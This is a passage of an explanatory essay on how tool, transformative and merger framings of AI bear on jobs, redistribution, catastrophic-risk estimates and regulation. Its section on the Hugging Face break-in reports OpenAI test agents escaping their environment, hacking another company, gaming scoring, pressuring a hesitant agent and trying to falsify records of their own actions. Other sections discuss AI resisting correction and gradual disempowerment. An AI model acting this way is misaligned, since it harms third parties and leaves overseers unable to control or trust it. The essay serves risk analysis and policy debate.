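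We can't infer the sign of ω from either category, though. A lawyer who tells Claude to translate a contract has automated the translation, and she may be worth more to her firm as a result. An accountant who works closely with AI all day is a clear example of augmentation, but if he gets through twice as much work, his firm may need only half as many accountants. Wages depend on whether the whole job still needs a person, and on how much more of the work customers want when it gets cheaper.

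Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users from April 2026, and those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. But more than a third of all respondents thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year. The respondents were frequent users of one company's product, and many were programmers and managers, so their views may not be typical.

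### The dispute over young workers

People who haven't been hired yet may be most at risk. In a March 2026 paper described by TechInformed, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations.

This fits what employers said in interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), in which people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and people at only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent.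 Neely points out that Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, so the figures can't be treated as a count for all companies.

Anthropic has seen the same thing among its own staff. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, although the company tripled in size over the past year. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced, so human attention had become the bottleneck.

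We would expect scarce attention if AI complements experienced staff, while the fall in junior hiring suggests that it replaces beginners. Growiec and colleagues' model can't represent a firm where AI is a tool for some staff and a substitute for others, because it combines all human thinking into a single quantity, H, with a single ω. This evidence comes from an AI developer, however, which is an unusual employer.

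Figures for the wider economy are harder to interpret. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 in 21 American states. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, the number of young workers fell by about 13 per cent in the industries most exposed to AI and rose by about 9 per cent in the others. Older workers' employment in the exposed industries hardly changed. Adjusted for changes in older workers' employment in both groups of industries, the relative fall in young workers' employment in the exposed industries was about 16 per cent.

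Meng and Chen then ran the same comparison on earlier downturns. It gave about 15 per cent for the period around the 2001 recession and 18 per cent for 2008–09, long before generative AI existed. Young people in the industries now exposed to AI seem to do badly in downturns anyway. Their result from a second data source, a national household survey, shrinks from about 12 per cent to 2 per cent when they average the data differently. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier downturns, but apparently not in the recent decline. We would expect that difference if AI were doing junior work, though the estimate is imprecise.

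Studies of individual firms also disagree. Among those Meng and Chen review, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at American firms that adopted AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline tied to adoption in Denmark. Another team linked the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Young people probably have a harder time getting into jobs exposed to AI than they did in 2022, but nobody has shown how much of this AI has caused. To find out, researchers would need employers' records of whom they hired and replaced, matched to when they began using AI.

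If AI is the cause, the tool framing creates its own problem. Under this framing, experienced human judgement stays scarce and valuable, but people gain that experience by starting as juniors. Neely describes a company that decided to do without junior analysts because AI let its executives query the database themselves. Juniors learn what to question by writing those queries and defending the results. A firm that skips this training saves money, but the whole profession later has fewer experienced people.

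### Training and worker-friendly design

As long as production needs human thinking, the most useful policies raise its supply and value. Retraining helps displaced workers move into tasks that still need people, and subsidies for junior posts could preserve a way for new workers to gain expertise. The design of AI products also affects wages. Autor and Thompson, cited by Korinek and colleagues, found that automating the less expert parts of a job tends to raise wages for the remaining work, while automating the expert parts lowers them. A radiologist would probably gain from software that handled her paperwork and lose from software that read the difficult scans.

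Designers influence how much work people delegate to AI. Anthropic found that people delegated more in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, even when they used the same class of model, and concluded that the product probably mattered more than the model. A hospital, for example, could keep a doctor's skills in use by buying a system that prompts her for her reading before showing its own.

These measures become less effective as ω rises above zero. A company that can buy the whole job cheaply has little reason to pay for a design that keeps people involved, and retraining a worker for a task that AI will soon do only postpones the problem. Governments could slow automation itself. Korinek and Suh find that this could bring workers large gains in an AGI scenario, but it would sacrifice a growing fraction of output. In that situation, letting the machines work and sharing the proceeds would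 in principle sacrifice less output.

### Sharing the income from machines

Growiec and colleagues compare the main ways to do this, assuming that AI is aligned and people still control the economy. They find that several popular proposals would do little in the long run.

| Policy | Effect on income inequality if AI does all the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lowers it | Fails if people can sell their shares |
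| Tax on capital, paid out as basic income | Lowers it | Owners can hide capital or move it abroad |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out as basic income | Lowers it a little | Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as basic income | Lowers it a little | Misses whatever AI uses for purposes other than human consumption |
| Tax on AI services, paid out as basic income | None in the long run | AI's share of income shrinks towards zero |

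A universal basic income gives everyone the same regular payment without conditions. Growiec and colleagues call it neutral for inequality by itself, because an equal payment leaves the gaps between people's incomes unchanged. It does reduce the ratios, however. If one person earns 10 and another 90, giving each of them 50 leaves the gap at 80 but cuts the ratio from 9 to about 2.3. More importantly, they point out that the effect depends on who pays for it, and a basic income that workers funded from their own shrinking wages would achieve little.

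The payment also has to grow with the economy. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, so a fixed payment would halve relative to output in just over four years. Growiec and colleagues would link the payment to income from capital. Trials have found that basic income does little to discourage work, but no country has adopted one permanently. A trial in a normal economy also can't show what happens when most people have no wages to add to it.

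In the short run, a tax on AI services, such as a charge for each token (the small chunk of text that language models process), might reduce inequality even more than a capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. Growiec and colleagues reject it as a lasting solution because they expect competition for scarce hardware to leave AI software with almost none of the income. This prediction, like their forecast for machine owners, assumes that hardware will stay scarce. If hardware kept pace with AI, software would keep earning a large share of income and the tax would keep raising money.

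A tax on capital targets the part of the economy where its supporters expect income to end up. The difficulty is political as much as technical. If one country acts alone, data centres may move elsewhere, and capital owners can lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. Selling permits to build robots and computing power, as in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, would work much like a capital tax but be harder to evade, because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

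Universal basic capital gives people a share of capital, for instance through a public fund that owns part of every large company and pays everyone an equal dividend. Growiec and colleagues prefer it because it changes who owns the machines as well as who receives the income, and because the dividends grow automatically with the capital. People must not be able to sell their shares or accumulate more, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. If people merged with AI and could buy better thinking, implants would be a form of capital too, and a fund that owned only companies would miss the income that enhanced people earned as salaries.

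These problems are harder for countries without leading AI companies. If foreigners own the machines and the software, the income goes abroad before the government can redistribute it. Inequality within the country might even fall, but only because the country as a whole would be poorer than it could have been. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to base each company's contribution to the public fund on its sales in the country, wherever its computers are.

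Governments have to choose among these policies without knowing which case they are in. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues for keeping policy adaptable because Korinek and Suh's scenarios differ so starkly. Broad ownership of capital has an advantage because it also works as insurance. The dividends stay modest if AI remains a tool and people live mainly on their wages, but they grow if wages collapse and capital takes a larger share of income. However, a fund that pays such dividends takes years to build, and wages collapse after three years in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario.

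## Which dangers does each framing bring out?

The taxes and public funds that Growiec and colleagues compare can help only if people still run the economy and AI does what people intend. Each framing suggests different ways these two conditions could fail.

| Framing | Main dangers | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Misuse, accidents, concentrated power | People who use AI badly, carelessly or too successfully |
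| Transformative | Misaligned systems, loss of control | AI that pursues something nobody intended |
| Merger | Lost identity, dependence, a divided species | The machine part of a person, its maker, and the gap between people with and without one |

### What could go wrong in each future

If AI is a tool, the harm it does depends mostly on who uses it. Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security in their reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Programs that find security flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Even so, in the early days of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI may upset the balance between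 attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

They are less worried about biological attacks because an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The historical record supports their view more strongly for software than for biology. A hospital can patch its computers overnight, while vaccinating a country takes much longer.

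Accidents need no attacker. Everyone involved wanted Epic's sepsis tool to work, and it still missed most cases.

The danger of concentrated power can grow as AI becomes more obedient. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom might refuse an order. AI that replaced them and reliably did what its owner wanted would remove that check. So the better control over AI that the tool camp hopes for doesn't protect people from whoever has that control.

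The tool camp says little about dangers beyond these. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original essay, which Jotwell quotes, that they didn't find it "necessary or useful" to imagine a more distant future, since they reject a fast take-off.

In the transformative framing, the main danger is misalignment, and Growiec and Prettner show how a misaligned AI can do harm without being hostile. Suppose an AI runs the economy to maximise human consumption, but its measure of consumption leaves out fresh water. Supplying water uses resources and adds nothing to measured consumption, so the AI supplies as little as possible. A measure can also include too much. If it counts pleasure from a new and deadly drug, the AI will produce the drug.

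People could fix such mistakes if the AI let them. But an AI can achieve more of almost any open-ended goal by staying switched on, keeping that goal unchanged and gathering resources, so it has a reason to resist correction. Growiec and Prettner therefore think people would have to get the goals right on the first attempt, before AI took over.

In the merger framing, things could go wrong even if every device worked as advertised. A person might gradually lose her identity while approving of each step. She would also depend on AI more deeply than someone who uses a separate machine. Growiec and Prettner describe a world where the AI stops working after people have forgotten how to run their own factories. In such a failure, a merged person would also lose part of her own thinking.

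Dividing humanity into enhanced and unenhanced people would strain institutions that assume adults have roughly similar abilities, such as equal voting rights and binding contracts. If the enhanced could out-think everyone else as easily as a parent out-thinks a toddler, they might see little reason to keep those rules, and the unenhanced majority might try to restrict them first. This danger is much more speculative than the others, since no implant yet makes anyone more intelligent. Dependence on implants is already a real problem for the patients whose eye implants were abandoned.

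### Four probabilities

Growiec and Prettner arrange the dangers of the transformative framing as a tree with four branchings. Each has a probability:

- **p₁:** transformative AI arrives within some chosen period.
- **p₂:** if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can't interfere.
- **p₃:** if it takes over, its goals are misaligned from the start.
- **p₄:** if its goals are aligned at first, nobody can correct them later.

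Whether an AI accepts correction matters because even a well-meaning one could learn too late that something it does is harmful. For example, it might run industries whose pollution turns out to be lethal decades later. An AI with fixed goals would carry on even after the harm was discovered.

"Doom" here means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Two paths lead to it, so

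p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the first path has a probability of 0.5³ (12.5 per cent) and the second 0.5⁴ (6.25 per cent), for a total of about 19 per cent. In the other 81 per cent of cases, transformative AI doesn't arrive (50 per cent), arrives without taking over (25 per cent), or takes over and stays benevolent (about 6 per cent).

The formula also shows why the two camps work on different problems. Both paths include p₁ and p₂, so lowering either one reduces the total risk proportionally. If p₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the rest stay at 0.5, p(doom) falls to about 4 per cent. If p₃ falls to 0.1 instead, p(doom) is still about 14 per cent, because an AI that starts out aligned may resist correction later.

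Narayanan and Kapoor would give p₂ a low value, since they think people can control AI without aligning it. They might also lower p₁. If much of the remaining human work is controlling AI, machines aren't doing every valuable task, so AI isn't transformative by Growiec and Prettner's definition. The *AI 2027* team would give p₁ and p₂ high values and look to reduce the danger by lowering p₃ and p₄. An optimist who expects AI to take over and treat people well would need very low values for p₃ and p₄.

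An advocate of merger would have trouble answering the question about p₂. If merged people count as people, p₂ would be low even if they made every decision at machine speed, but if the machine part really decides, p₂ would be high. The tree has no branch for merger and no rule for choosing between these answers.

Two people can also agree on p(doom) but expect very different futures. The probabilities in this table come from three of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, and the last three columns follow from them.

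| View | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | People keep deciding | AI decides, and people flourish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 75% | 6% |
| AI arrives but probably doesn't take over | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 70% | 11% |
| AI probably takes over but is probably benevolent | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 65% |

Growiec and Prettner chose these values themselves. They match each set of four to a well-known person's published estimate of the probability of doom, but warn readers not to attribute the four numbers to that person. They know of no study that has asked experts for these numbers. Published estimates of the overall probability range from 0 to almost 100 per cent, and in a survey they cite, experts who see AI as a controllable tool give low estimates.

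The probability p₂ is especially awkward to estimate because the tree places takeover before alignment, even though a misaligned AI is more likely to attempt a takeover than an aligned one. The arithmetic still works, but nobody can estimate p₂ without already having a view about alignment.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the tree also leaves out misuse and accidents, so they think the total risk is higher. A defender of the tool framing could set p₂ to zero and get a p(doom) of zero, even though someone could still use AI to start a pandemic.

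### How much risk is worth taking?

Whether 19 per cent or even 1 per cent is acceptable depends on how much the wealth on the good branches is worth. Growiec and Prettner measure the value of consumption C, in multiples of what a person needs to survive, as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where a higher θ means that extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. Death has a value of zero.

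As a simplified example, suppose people now consume ten times what they need to survive. If θ is 2, their lives have a value of 0.9, and infinite wealth could raise that value only to 1, so no amount of wealth would justify more than a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If θ is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of C, which has no upper limit. A hundredfold rise in consumption would then triple the value of life, so accepting a two-thirds risk of extinction in exchange for that rise would break even.

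Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1, which fits most estimates of how individuals behave. They conclude that even a low p(doom) justifies heavy spending on safety, and that giving up transformative AI may sometimes be the better choice. But those estimates come from people's decisions about their own money and time, and it is doubtful that they apply to the survival of a species. Growiec and Prettner also point out that a few company heads and politicians will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks.

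### Losing influence without a rebellion

Growiec and Prettner's p₂ includes takeovers in which people voluntarily hand decisions over to AI to save money or keep up with competitors. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) worked out this possibility in detail in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

The danger starts at work, when a firm replaces an employee with AI because the AI is cheaper. The firm later replaces her manager because he has become the slowest part of the process. Each decision is sensible, and a firm that refuses to make such changes may lose its customers. Workers lose their wages and their power to strike.

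A government funded by taxing its citizens needs them to be healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. If it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead, it could ignore them with little consequence.

Culture changes too. In the past, a belief that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with them. Once machines do the work, a society can adopt such beliefs and stay productive. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which gives governments new influence over opinion and makes it harder for citizens to organise.

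People normally use one of these systems to repair another, for example by voting for laws that restrain companies or striking to put pressure on a government. If they lose influence over all of them together, they can no longer do this. People also need a lot of land, energy and food, which institutions that no longer need people might put to other uses. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

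Gradual loss of control falls between the tool and transformative framings. Every AI system might do what its owner asks, as in the tool framing, while people still end up with as little power as in the transformative one. A circuit breaker wouldn't help, because no single system would be malfunctioning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this danger as unintentional and spread over many systems, with no single defining event. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from how society integrates AI and meets people's basic needs.

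In a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, dangers that the tool camp already recognises lead to catastrophe. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly weaken society until one more shock makes it collapse. If that is right, treating misuse as a series of separate incidents would underestimate the danger.

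### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, is the fullest reply to Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that someone has to own the machines. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They can pay AI to invest their money, and their spending decides which films and ideas make a profit. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could also ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, so it is hard to see why they would keep competing until they did.

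On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality of power rather than everyone losing power. The author guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite solved alignment.

The objection works well against the claim about everyone, but it offers little reassurance to people who own no capital. It also assumes that property rights will hold. Those rights depend on courts and police to enforce them, and the process is predicted to weaken people's control over those institutions. Even if the rights hold, an owner who can't follow what AI does with her fortune has very little control over it.

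Much therefore depends on how well aligned the AI is. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that is aligned enough not to seize power, but not enough to warn people and help them keep theirs. This middle state may not last, according to the notes, because millions of AI systems working on alignment for years would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging it. The notes also give a reason to doubt that handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad, which is that people are often selfish and incompetent. Whether that is convincing depends on whether one values self-government for its own sake or cares only about results.

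A slow process should also leave time to respond. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments would waste that time by repeatedly moving money and staff from prevention to the most visible crisis, until nobody was left who could plan for the long term. In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a formal way to contest AI decisions. These dates depend on the model's assumptions and shouldn't carry much weight, but the mechanism is familiar from health services that cut prevention to pay for emergencies.

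Jedlička doubts that people would be so passive. He complains that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, as though nobody would notice, organise or resist. Recent events partly support him. Within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, there were questions from Congress, an industry pledge and a bill to ban superintelligence, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. But gradual disempowerment would involve no such dramatic event or obvious culprit.

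Jedlička also describes a danger that none of the three framings covers. A rumour that a healthy bank will fail can ruin it by making customers withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their country's power might start a serious conflict before AI can do either. He calls this a "social singularity". It depends on what people believe about AI, so it could happen even if the tool camp is right about the technology.

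### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they set up their unauthorised message board in a shared internal service and reached the internet through the same service. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

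Their motive was narrow. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the test never checked the method, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

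In the tool framing, human carelessness explains how OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid blame and makes its products look powerful. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, also blames the people who designed the test.

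Plenty of evidence supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. Staff had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know what it meant. They had the affected service rebuilt, which unintentionally erased the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had a new board.

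But carelessness only explains why the agents could get out, and doesn't explain why they tried. Nobody had asked the model to attack another company, although *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, as saying that it "was doing what it was asked". Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and one hesitated until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Faulty tools don't usually hide what they have done, but agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

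The transformative camp sees these facts as an early case of people losing control of AI. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has long worried about AI, thinks worse losses of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer says he hasn't seen a language model act with more autonomy in a cyber operation. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that helped to produce the main model responsible, and the model's training had rewarded some of the cheating.

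This explanation tends to leave out how much the agents depended on human decisions. People reduced the safeguards, set tasks that may have been impossible, gave the agents no good way to give up, and restarted the tests. The agents were pursuing a better score, not power for its own sake, although some collected passwords and access that might be useful later in pursuing it. They also got in each other's way, and people eventually stopped them. Scientific American describes the disclosed damage as limited. The incident is therefore better evidence for p₃ than for p₂, because it shows that training can produce goals nobody intended, but not that AI could keep control of anything important.

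This evidence calls for some caution because METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR says the company removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

OpenAI has responded to both explanations at once, with stricter isolation and with more alignment training and monitoring. That is sensible, but if such incidents stop, outsiders won't know which change worked. To find out, researchers could put newly trained agents in a sealed copy of the old test, with all its gaps, and see whether they still try to get out.

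## What would each framing have governments do?

OpenAI could act on both explanations of the break-in at once, but governments can't always combine approaches that way. A law that limits the most powerful AI to a few companies leaves inspectors with fewer companies to watch, but it gives those companies power over everyone else. Taxes and basic income affect who gets the money from AI. The harder disputes between the framings are about who may build AI, who may use it and who is responsible for the harm it causes.

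### Preparing society instead of restricting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience at the centre of AI policy. Suppose criminals use AI to find a flaw in a hospital's booking software. A resilient hospital has already used AI to look for such flaws, keeps backups the criminals can't reach, and has staff who can run the clinics on paper for a week. These measures don't depend on which model the criminals used or where they got it.

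*AI as Normal Technology* sorts resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research, transparency rules for developers and technical expertise in government
- strengthening defences directly, with early warning systems, incident reporting and help for defenders who adopt AI
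- spreading AI and control over it, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one

Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three groups would help however AI develops. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

Their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson gives examples. Governments could pay people to find flaws in the software of schools and power grids, as technology companies already do for their own products. Firms that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better. Trusted experts could try to make dangerous compounds using AI, to see which safeguards fail. These measures would also work against an attacker who used a textbook instead of AI.

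Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US government is bad at all three. They also think restricting a handful of companies is easier and feels more satisfying. This explanation counts against their plan, which relies on governments becoming good at something they have long neglected.

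The tool framing would have governments assign everyday harms to regulators who know the field. The agency that approves medical devices would judge software that reads scans, and a banking regulator would judge software that grants loans. A model's developer can't foresee all these uses, so Narayanan and Kapoor would usually place control as close to the user as possible. They also want rules to distinguish between tasks. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" treats a program that rejects claims the same as one that only reads scanned forms. If a law recognises only "automated" and "not automated" decisions, a firm gets no credit for partial oversight such as a circuit breaker.

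Rules can also speed up adoption. American companies bought many more small drones after the aviation regulator set clear requirements for them in 2016.

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks liability already disciplines AI companies well enough to make an approval regime unnecessary. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will have to show that it was defective but not that its maker was careless. But the EU combines liability with its AI Act, which sets requirements in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor see liability as useful but limited, because it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits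 may discourage good products. Liability also works poorly for very large harms, since no company can pay out more than it is worth.

### The case against restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They doubt that governments could enforce it. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though inspectors can track enriched uranium. The main methods for building AI are public, and they estimate that widely available models trail the best by a few months at most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) suggests a somewhat longer gap in hacking ability, which is enough time to patch a lot of software but not to replace a health service's old computers.

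They also think nonproliferation is brittle. A single theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, could defeat it. Thousands of products built on the same few models would also share the same flaws, so one attack could spread across many of them, as worms did across Windows computers in the 2000s. And as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce the restrictions.

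Kapoor and Narayanan call a policy "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software. The government eventually gave up, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. They also mention dynamite, whose use by terrorists led people to accept much more surveillance. The history of encryption supports their case less than they suggest, because encryption mostly protects people, while the same AI can both find a flaw and exploit it.

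### Acting before deployment

The transformative camp has few objections to most resilience measures, but doubts that a society could recover from losing control of a superintelligence. Because that harm could be permanent, the camp thinks governments have to prevent it.

Aguirre would start with computing power, because inspectors can measure it. Companies would report how much they used to train and run their systems, and governments would set hard caps on both. The cap on training would limit how capable a system can become, while the cap on operation would hold back a company like OpenBrain by limiting how fast its systems can work. Security features built into the chips could help enforce the caps, and only a few companies make those chips.

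Autonomy is harder to measure, so Aguirre would discourage it through liability. Developers who combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system would have to pay for any harm it caused, however careful they had been. Those who left out at least one of the three could qualify for an exemption. The most capable systems would also need strong safety guarantees before anyone developed them.

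A cap on computing power can slow AI development for a time, but it loses its effect as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given system halves every year, after ten years the system needs about a thousandth as much. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually it would cover fairly ordinary machines.

#### A deal between the United States and China

The most detailed plan from this camp comes from Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, who present it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo set out four principles:

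- **Buy time.** AI research continues at an ordinary pace, without an intelligence explosion.
- **Open up research.** Companies publish how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly.
- **Keep it reversible.** If the deal fails, the world returns to roughly where it started.

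The last principle is needed because computing power would keep growing during the deal. If the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The plan is therefore to destroy the data centres built since the deal, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did. Rodriguez and Cox report the team's estimate that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in data centres large enough to declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. In the mid-2030s, the participants would pause AI development at the level of top human experts, and the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved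 alignment.

Life would still change very quickly. In the scenario, countries cap economic growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can reveal a broken promise but can't give either government a reason to keep its promises as technology and leaders change. Each side would also have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for settling disputes. Many of the systems needed for verification don't exist yet.

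Opening up research also makes cheating easier. If companies publish better methods, a secret project needs fewer smuggled chips. The team thinks such a project couldn't keep pace with the open ones, but it could catch up by continuing after they paused. The deal therefore depends heavily on finding secret projects early.

Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he wants with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials worked together constantly while spying on each other. But they had a common enemy, and neither the American nor the Chinese government yet treats AI as one. He and his colleagues put the chance of anything like their plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and he thinks there would be about a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it did. For now, he would have America regulate its own companies first and invite China to match it. One rule might require companies to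 use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research.

#### Outside testing and a wait between models

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes something milder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants American law to slow the leading companies down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the details:

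- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block releases, training and internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
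- A much more capable new model couldn't help to develop later ones during a waiting period.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power over training and internal use is the biggest departure from the tool framing, in which regulators mainly check products. A rule that applied only to products would not have covered Agent-4, which becomes dangerous in *AI 2027* before OpenBrain sells it to anyone, or the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

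Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The earlier example of a research team that doubles its speed with every advance shows how such a wait could affect progress. Suppose the team must wait three months before using each advance in its research, but keeps working with its older AI in the meantime. The table gives the number of months each advance takes.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
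|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Three-month wait | 12 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 27 |

The fourth advance arrives only four and a half months late, because the older AI still does useful work. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a similar delay from a much more detailed model. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later, and nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. If Anthropic kept up its experimental 14-day wait, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

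Lifland supports the wait but would make it longer. He also doubts that America could make the risks "very small", as Amodei hopes, by acting alone. He thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international deal. Amodei would instead protect the lead by blocking chip exports to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres and guarding models against theft. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

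### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often by making it harder for rivals to enter the market. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In October he attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

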